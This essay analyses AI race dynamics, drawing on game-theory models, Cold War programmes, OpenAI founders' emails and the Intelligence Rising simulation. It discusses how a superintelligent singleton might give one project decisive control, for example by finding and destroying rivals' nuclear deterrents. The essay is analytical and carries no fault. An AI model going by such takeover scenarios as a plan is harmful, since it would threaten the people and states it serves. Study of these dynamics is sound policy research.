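Experiments confirm that people pay attention to a rival's position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a similar game with two or more companies. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1, while an unsafe one moves it forward by 1.5 but raises its risk of losing the prize. Every company has to take part, so the game can show how carefully players race but not whether they would have chosen to race at all.

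No model published in 2025 or 2026 seems to let projects choose both whether to race and how carefully while they are unsure whether any rival exists. *Demonstrating Restraint* involves only two states, which know of each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may have more. Roussel and colleagues let states pause, but each state knows how far ahead or behind it is. None of these models seems to test what happens when a project reveals its aims but conceals its capabilities, or when projects that disagree about whether a singleton is worth its downsides can also hide.

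A small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model, which they did not make themselves, suggests that this combination could matter. It has two possible teams, with μ and enmity both at 1, and each team knows only its own capability. If each is certain that the other is racing, the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Cutting corners endangers a team's success whether or not it has a rival, but helps only if it has one. So if each team sees only a 40 percent chance that the other exists, it is an equilibrium for both to take full precautions, and this holds until the chance of a rival exceeds one half. In the earlier example, a 40 percent chance of a hidden optimist was enough to make a sceptic with a cost of 28 start racing. Fear of a hidden rival might therefore draw a project into a race and still leave it more careful than a project that knows it has a rival.

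## What happened in past races against hidden rivals?

The closest historical parallels to a race against a hidden project are the weapons and space programmes of the twentieth century. Writers on AI races often cite the first atomic bomb and the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). They also mention the Soviet biological weapons programme, South Africa's nuclear weapons and the Sputnik satellite. In each case the feared rival was a known state, which could hide whether it had a programme or how far the work had gone.

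| Programme | What rivals believed | What was true | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–45 | Germany might be ahead | Germany scaled back in 1942 | The Allies built a bomb and carried on after the fear faded |
| Allied bomb, 1942–45 | Nobody was close to a bomb | The Allies were building one | Germany did not speed up |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1957–61 | There might be 200 by mid-1961 | There were somewhere between a few and 25 | The US built about 1,000 |
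| US biological weapons after 1969 | Some Soviet officials thought work continued in secret | The programme had ended | The Soviet Union expanded its own |
| South African bomb, 1971–90 | Other states had suspicions but few details | South Africa built six weapons | Nobody raced |
| Soviet satellite, up to October 1957 | The Soviets were making slow progress | They were about to launch | The US hurried only after the launch |

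### Two bomb projects, each hidden from the other

The Allies began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard in the United States and Rudolf Peierls in Britain thought Hitler might get a bomb first. American fears peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the reactor work in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States could. Compton had no intelligence about the German work and was assuming that German scientists had got as far as his own. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American programme.

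According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme. The United States moved from research to production at about the same time.

The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no progress, partly because its agents could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat that conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was talking to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head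 of a mission that followed the troops into Europe, concluded from captured papers and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon.

The project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, who had helped start the British effort because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, but no other scientist there followed him. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Einstein had urged Roosevelt to act in 1939. In a remark quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, he later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

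Germany seems to have felt no similar pressure. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, finds few signs that German scientists suspected the Allies were building a bomb. After Germany surrendered, the British held ten of these scientists in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations. A few days before the news of Hiroshima, Walther Gerlach, one of the German programme's administrators, said that all the information they had received about enemy uranium work was absurd. When the news came, Heisenberg suggested that some American amateur had bluffed his own government.

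Early in 1945, German intelligence sent a list of technical questions to an agent in the United States, unaware that the FBI controlled him. The list asked where the Americans produced heavy water and how their laboratories protected staff from radiation. The Americans had already built huge reactors that didn't use heavy water. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from people who wanted help with their own reactor. The German scientists believed they were ahead and that the Allies would be desperate to buy their research after the war.

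This evidence is limited because the recordings survive only in English translation, the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded, and Kurt Diebner, who led a separate research group, hardly spoke. Still, Goudsmit also found in his investigation that the Germans were unaware of Allied work.

Allied physicists had stopped publishing on fission, which gave outsiders a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody was citing his paper on the subject and concluded that the Americans must have a nuclear programme. The German chemist Otto Hahn also remarked on the lack of publications, but apparently only in captivity.

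Each side seems to have judged the other by its own view of whether a bomb was feasible. Compton thought it was, and so imagined a German one. The Germans thought a bomb was out of reach during the war and assumed this was true for everyone. In Baliga and Sjöström's model with correlated types, each player similarly judges its rival's willingness to arm partly from its own. Secrecy then kept both sides from correcting their mistakes, though this may have changed little for Germany, which was too short of labour and raw materials to copy the Manhattan Project even if it had known about it.

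### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, before the United States had a working one. American planners feared that the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy US bombers on the ground, and so could attack without much fear of retaliation. In an estimate published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, US analysts considered three possible Soviet programmes. The two larger ones could threaten American bomber bases from the beginning of 1961, and the smallest could devastate large cities at some point that year.

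The estimates for mid-1961 fell sharply as the date approached and passed. The 1960 figures in this table come from the declassified *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the later ones come from documents the State Department published.

| When and by whom | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| 1960, Air Force | 200 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | 50 |
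| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States actually had 40 missiles in 1961 and the Soviet Union had 4. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation at the time, also gave the Soviet figure as four. The September estimate, which the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), instead gave a range from "a few launchers" to 25. The United States was ahead even at the top of that range.

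The analysts thought the Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a small number of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better design. Meanwhile, the Soviets had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. A CIA essay attributes the dispute to a major "information gap", which agents, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. Even then, the Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, disagreed with the rest of the intelligence community and expected the Soviets to have about 250 ICBM launchers by mid-1963.

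Secrecy was only part of the cause, because Soviet leaders also boasted. Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the State Department text describes sustained propaganda to create an image of great ICBM strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Soviet leaders expected the United States to accept that it was far behind and give in to their demands. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, the Soviets treated the two sides' efforts as strategic substitutes, where more effort by one side leads the other to do less. The Americans responded as if the efforts were complements, and did more. The bluff depended on secrecy, since anyone able to count the missiles would have known the claims were false, but secrecy without the boasts might have caused less alarm.

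American politics also sustained the fear. John Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a recollection by someone who worked on the problem at the National Security Agency, describes press reports that credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers and the United States with none.

The United States kept building missiles after it learned the true size of the Soviet force. Its own force grew from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. In mid-1964, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 205 to 235 launchers, according to another State Department document. The new information may have helped officials resist even larger demands. The military writer John D. Gresham recounts that the head of Strategic Air Command pressed for about 10,000 missiles,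 ten times what the country eventually built.

The United States had reasons to keep building missiles. The analysts who cut the estimate in September 1961 still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and they forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. Because missile sites take years to build, a cautious planner wouldn't have stopped at 40. But these reasons don't obviously justify a force several times larger than the Soviet one.

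The Soviets did eventually race. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes later American errors to analysts' failure to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or exceed US missile deployments. Forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low, and by October 1972 US intelligence counted more than 1,500 Soviet ICBM launchers. The American build-up probably encouraged the Soviet one, although the Soviets may have been planning a large force from the start.

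### A programme that had already ended

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. A few months later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and it violated the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975.

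If Soviet leaders believed that the Americans had gone underground, they were racing against a hidden programme that didn't exist. Raymond Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote the main history of the Soviet programme, interviewed former weapons scientists. In briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told all the interviewees who worked in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, adds that some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, though military planners might have believed them.

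He doubts that the heads of Soviet intelligence did. They saw the raw reports and would have known that the American programme had closed, but they didn't necessarily tell anyone lower down. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money from the Politburo. Secrecy within the Soviet government made such claims hard to challenge, because very few officials had clearance to know that the biological programme existed.

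The programme's main advocates had their own reasons to promote it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Leonid Brezhnev, wanted the Soviet Union to catch up in genetic engineering. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten drugs but give full support to one weapon. He could argue that the Americans were likely to use the new techniques to make weapons, whether or not he believed it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, had to defend the programme against colleagues who thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear ones.

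Official Soviet accusations are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes an almost continuous Soviet campaign of false allegations about American biological attacks from 1949 to 1988. A secret decree of August 1967 is better evidence because it was not written for the public. It reviewed what the leadership saw as an extensive American chemical and biological programme and called for matching preparations. But the Americans did have a biological programme in 1967, and the decree is still secret. The intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found only a reference to it in an archive index.

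In the late 1960s, the US government ran a covert campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this a horrendous mistake. They think it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed, and the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying that it may also have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production.

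*Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) also asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans and passed on some of the false information. The Soviet leadership intensified its biological work in January 1973, about when this information was arriving. But it had approved the expansion more than a year earlier, so these later reports could have enlarged the programme but not started it.

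Many people inside the programme probably believed in a secret American effort, but the best-informed intelligence chiefs probably did not. We don't know what Brezhnev and his colleagues believed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

The Americans had tried to be open about stopping. They let journalists watch the disposal of the weapons, and in August 1972 they showed a Soviet delegation the former weapons laboratories they were turning over to cancer research. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas writes that suspicion could survive such visits because of a theory that the work had moved from the closed government laboratories to universities and private companies. Opening the known sites couldn't disprove this. The American and Soviet negotiators had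 also removed a British proposal for on-site inspections from the treaty.

The Soviet biological weapons programme outlasted any fear that might have helped to start it. Ken Alibek, who helped to run it between 1988 and 1992, describes a network of more than forty sites in his memoir, *Biohazard*. The History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents which show that Soviet leaders were still debating how to cover up the programme in the last years of the Cold War. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992, but outsiders have never been able to confirm that the military laboratories complied.

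The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was the largest in history, yet it didn't provoke an American one. At first the West knew little about it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, an accident that Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate to 1982. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The United States and Britain protested but didn't resume making biological weapons. The Americans had given theirs up partly because they thought them militarily useless, so even a rival's huge arsenal gave them little reason to rebuild their own.

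### A hidden bomb and a public satellite

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, before dismantling them all. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy helped South Africa avoid a race, because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. (They call the first weapon thermonuclear, but South Africa's bombs were simpler fission devices.) The United States was suspicious enough to cut off nuclear fuel supplies when South Africa refused reactor inspections, but other countries didn't realise how advanced the programme was.

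Secrecy probably made little difference here. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons and had no reason to race a country with six. South Africa's neighbours had reason to be afraid but lacked the means to build a bomb. If South Africa had announced its weapons in 1979, it would probably have faced sanctions or an attack, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say it was trying to avoid. The case is better evidence that a state can hide the extent of a weapons programme than that doing so prevents a race.

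Sputnik is a better example of openness starting a race. Before October 1957, the Americans and Soviets each knew the other was working on a satellite. The Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. Then the Soviets publicly launched Sputnik. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite project a priority again, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit about four months later.

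Four months is too short to build a space programme from nothing, so the American launch mostly shows how close the two sides already were. The larger response came over the following year, when the United States founded NASA and passed a law to pay for more scientific education. Until the Soviet launch, the Americans had been relaxed because they did not know how much progress the Soviets had made.

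Sputnik and the missile gap shouldn't count as independent evidence, because Sputnik contributed to the belief in the gap. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could carry a warhead to another continent, so the public success made it easier to believe Khrushchev's claims about missiles nobody could see.

### How much difference did secrecy make?

These cases are a biased sample. People remember the German bomb and the missile gap because the fear was intense and turned out to be wrong. Suppose governments have suspected a hidden rival programme a hundred times, raced in response ten times, and been mistaken in five of those races. A history of mistaken races would contain only those five, and its readers might conclude that suspicion usually leads to a needless race, when it did so five times in a hundred. The most successful secret programmes are also missing, because nobody has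 discovered them.

In less famous cases, the United States underestimated the Soviets. American officials expected them to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The United States also underestimated the Soviet satellite effort in 1957 and the growth of the Soviet missile force later in the 1960s. It overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet in the mid-1950s, shortly before making the same mistake about missiles. So secrecy made rivals' estimates less accurate, but it didn't always make them more frightening.

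Whether observers overestimated or underestimated a hidden rival seems to have depended on what they already knew or believed. They grew more fearful when the rival had recently shown some ability, as Germany had with fission and the Soviet Union with Sputnik, or had only just given up a programme, as the United States had in 1969. Without such a sign, or when observers firmly believed the weapon was impractical, secrecy led to complacency. This only partly fits Hoffman's claim about secrecy, since the Germans hardly considered that a hidden rival might exist.

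None of the cases tests his claim in its purest form, because nobody in them feared an unidentified actor. Compton, the American missile analysts and the Soviet officials who suspected a secret American programme all knew which country to watch. They could send spies or, by 1961, take photographs from above.

It is also hard to separate the effect of secrecy from the other motives for these programmes. The Americans became more afraid of a German bomb as they became more confident that a bomb would work, and that confidence was a reason to build one in wartime whatever Germany was doing. The missile build-up served the Air Force and a presidential candidate, and Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories. Each of them could point to a hidden rival, and secrecy made that argument hard to rebut, but some of these programmes might have gone ahead without secrecy.

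How governments acted after learning the truth about their rivals gives a rough idea of how much the fear still mattered by then. When the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb, they had already spent most of the money and were within months of finishing their own, so the remaining cost was small compared with the prize. A government in that position can rationally finish a project it would never have started had it known the truth. The American response to the missile gap is harder to explain this way, because the United States had only about 40 ICBMs when it learned that the gap did not exist, and it built more than nine tenths of its eventual force afterwards.

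## Has disagreement about a singleton made AI developers and governments race?

People who study AI disagree about whether it could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, so the disagreement Hoffman's argument depends on does exist. It is harder to show that this disagreement has made anyone race, because a company that fears a rival's singleton and a company that wants a rival's customers will both hire the best researchers and buy as many chips as they can. The best evidence of motive is what people said in private and what they did when their fear of a singleton conflicted with their other interests.

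### The dispute over a decisive advantage

The case for a decisive advantage starts with AI systems doing AI research. If they can write better AI software and help design and manufacture better chips, each generation will speed up work on the next. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think we are likely to see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. At that pace, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a project with a big enough lead could take over the world.

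Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to states in June 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a passage in which he suggests that the military advantage from superintelligence may be comparable only to that from nuclear weapons, and predicts "complete dominance" for whoever has it. To stop a nuclear-armed loser from retaliating, the winner would have to find and destroy the loser's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks are among those who worry that a superintelligence could do this.

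Sceptics question each step. Even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it, and that takes time however quickly the idea arrived. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts part of this objection. If AI only matches human abilities, the advantage might go to the state that spreads it through its economy fastest, which may not be the state that invented it.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the step about nuclear weapons, arguing that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might also make some nuclear forces harder to destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that spies could soon wipe out a lead, and Rendall and colleagues cite the AI policy researcher Helen Toner for the same point in August 2026.

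One reply is that nobody can know the limits of something so much cleverer than people. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. On this view, asking whether it could disarm a nuclear power is like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon finds it hard to say anything constructive about something that is inconceivable by definition. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. It also doesn't address slow procurement, which limits what a state can build even with superhuman designs. Procurement would matter less for cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

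Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The rest thought this less likely than not. The survey question covers only the first step of the argument, because several countries could share a tenfold acceleration without any of them gaining control of the others.

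Most of these sceptics, unlike Hoffman's, doubt that an attempt at sole control would succeed. If governments shared that doubt, another state's bid for superintelligence would give them little reason to race.

People who doubt that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage might still worry about what others believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had questioned the decisive advantage, but a year later, in a joint paper with Rendall, they warned that fears of a disarming first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis even if those fears were unjustified.

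### OpenAI's founders and DeepMind

OpenAI is the best-documented case of people starting an AI project out of fear of another one. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched it as a non-profit in December 2015. They feared DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Many of their emails are public because Musk later sued. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk was seeking more than $130 billion when the trial opened in April 2026, and that he accused Altman and Brockman of swindling him.

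In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". This is how a defensive racer reasons. Altman considers a world in which nobody builds AI, gives up on it because others will build it regardless, and concludes that he should build it too, though he doesn't say that he would stop if Google did.

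Musk feared DeepMind in particular. In an email of 19 February 2016 that OpenAI later published, he wrote that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though it might not pass 50 percent. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later, when Brockman asked how much to pay new researchers, Musk told him to go higher. He said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

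That is very close to Hoffman's idea of a singleton, and Musk says a rival wants one. He gives no evidence in the email that DeepMind had this philosophy, but only his belief that it did matters for explaining why he raced.

A 10 percent chance of a singleton can be enough to justify joining a race if the resources required are worth little compared with what is at stake. Suppose they are worth 1 percent of the value of controlling a singleton, and both racers have even odds of controlling any singleton that emerges. Joining is then worth 5 percent of that value, five times the resources required. But racing alone is also worthwhile unless the project values a multipolar world at more than 90 percent of sole control. So when racing requires so little, very few projects race purely for defense. Those that join either want to control a singleton themselves or value a multipolar world nearly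 as much as sole control.

OpenAI's founders claimed to prefer sharing control of AI. In June 2015 Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to keep any single company or person from controlling AI.

They also gave up some money at first. A non-profit couldn't make them rich in the usual way, and they warned in their draft launch announcement that the pay would be low compared with other offers. Brockman was trying to hire a researcher who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares, while OpenAI's standard offer was a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. This counts against profit as the original motive, but not against prestige, since the first people to build general AI would become famous.

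Much of what OpenAI did next would have made sense for any new company competing for scarce researchers. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

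### From fear to profit

The founders soon came to care more about money because they were trying to keep up with Google. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would have to increase its spending on hardware exponentially every year, although he thought general AI might ultimately cost less than $10 billion. That month Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and thought OpenAI should remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and turn into a government project at some later date.

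Donations looked too small to fund OpenAI's work. Brockman reported in January 2018 that people were willing to donate but far more willing to invest. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's published emails also show Musk insisting that the project needed billions of dollars a year immediately. So even a developer that began racing out of fear may need investors to keep up, and investors expect a return. Fear and profit then both push the developer to go faster, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributes.

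OpenAI's founders had trouble separating fear of world domination from ordinary competition. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. They asked Altman whether general AI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. By January 2018 Musk was warning that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without dramatic action. Either fear of world domination or fear of losing an ordinary contest could explain that warning.

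Sutskever and Brockman's email was mainly about control. Musk wanted more than half the shares in the new company and said that he would "unequivocally" control it at first. He promised that this would change quickly, and proposed a board that might grow to sixteen people, on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the structure still gave Musk a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that he had shown during the negotiations how much control mattered to him. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and so thought it a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

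Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The others decided to keep the non-profit for the time being. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman told the jury in May 2026 that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that perhaps he should pass it to his children.

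Sceptics who merge to stop an optimist face the same problem of trust. OpenAI's founders stopped trusting one another long before there was any prize, and this led to another company joining the race. Fortune quotes a post in which OpenAI complains that Musk told its founders they would fail, started a competitor and then sued them.

The emails also show that the founders expected to become more secretive. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research might be dangerous. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, since an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware might otherwise use their work to build something unsafe. He thought "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine to keep the science private, although sharing everything helped with recruitment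 for now. Musk agreed. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had told the public that it would spread AI technology as widely as possible.

All this evidence comes from a bitter dispute. OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its own website, some passages are blacked out, and Altman was testifying in his own defence. The others also wanted Musk's money in 2015 and 2016, which gave them a reason to share his fears or appear to. Musk had less reason to exaggerate in a private note about salaries. His emails are good evidence that fear of a rival's singleton helped bring about one major AI project, but much weaker evidence of why the industry has kept racing since.

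### A Manhattan Project against China

Governments have many more motives than a small group of founders does, and fewer of their private emails have been published. In 2024, the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made the most explicit official proposal for a race. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence.

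*The Manhattan Trap*, written that December, found that the recommendation to race was gaining influence but had not yet changed American military or industrial policy much. Most politicians wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which need not include racing to superintelligence. President Trump has since used more dramatic language, declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration wants "global AI dominance". Neither phrase makes clear whether the aim is a larger share of the market or control over other countries.

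The administration's chip policy is more informative. If the administration feared above all that China might build a superintelligence and dominate the world, it would be reluctant to sell China the hardware. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Some officials may still have this fear, but it didn't outweigh the case for selling. Early in 2025 the government also dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI, which suggests that it wasn't preparing for a state-led race.

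China doesn't clearly fit the role of optimist either. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China wants to do so. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation. In August 2026, for example, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". As with the American Air Force during the missile gap, people with something to gain from a threat may sincerely believe in it, so their interest is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it.

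Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, or wants investors and customers to think so. It doesn't show that the Chinese government shares that ambition, or that either wants sole control. If the government did have a secret programme, its public statements might be much the same as they are now.

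The United States may look more like an optimist to China than China does to the United States. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving the United States without an equal rival. A coalition of democracies isn't a single agent, and Amodei doesn't speak for the American government. But *The Manhattan Trap* argues that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

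Aschenbrenner defends racing as a way to avoid disaster. He fears that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. He also thinks that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down at the critical moment to make the technology safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would neither attack before the United States finished nor hold out afterwards. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to improve safety, though the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

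Hoffman's first claim can apply here even if the feared rival does not want sole control. Suppose Americans wrongly believe that China seeks sole control and say they must get it first. China then hears the leading AI power announce that it intends to win. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted, even if China is not racing now. If China did start racing, the Americans' mistaken belief would appear to have been correct.

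### What opponents of a pause are afraid of

Responses to calls to halt the race help distinguish these motives. Someone who races only because rivals do should welcome a reliable agreement under which everyone stops, while someone who wants profit, prestige or control has a reason to reject even a perfect one.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute's polling found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

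The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba's plans and said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In September 2026 Trump played down further calls for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues write that critics of AI regulation, including Trump's administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

This argument for defensive racing applies only if one side stops alone. It gives no reason to reject a mutual pause that each side could verify, which both sides would accept in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. An opponent of a pause could consistently reply that no such deal is available because nobody could verify it. But the think tank also complained that a moratorium would delay innovation and empower bureaucracies. Those objections would remain even if China agreed to stop, so fear of China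 can't be its whole reason for opposing a moratorium.

An advantage for China could also mean something short of a singleton, such as more exports or a stronger navy. Leaders who expected only that would still have reason to compete, but not to sacrifice everything to come first. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of anything like it. If so, most of the government competition so far would have happened even if nobody had thought of a singleton.

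### Simulated races

Simulations let researchers watch people respond to rivals' plans before anyone has built superintelligence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Small teams play the governments of the United States and China and large technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

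Each turn represents two years. A team picks two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice. The teams are heading towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, whether it is safe depends partly on another dice roll. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some endings everyone loses.

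The companies in the games nearly always raced, even when all research was public, so secrecy wasn't needed to start a race. States usually competed by funding, buying from or partnering with their companies, but in a large minority of games they competed directly. Many players knew about the dangers of AI before playing, and company teams spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was. Yet no team delayed deploying its finished system because of an imminent danger, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Some games included an earlier pause in development, and these games often ended better.

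Teams rarely gained a decisive advantage. Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, which left several powers in place. Occasionally a team built up enough capacity for cyberattacks to win before anyone had finished. Players also resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to take over the future. These results favour the sceptics only slightly, because the game ends too soon after the AI arrives to show whether several powers would continue to coexist.

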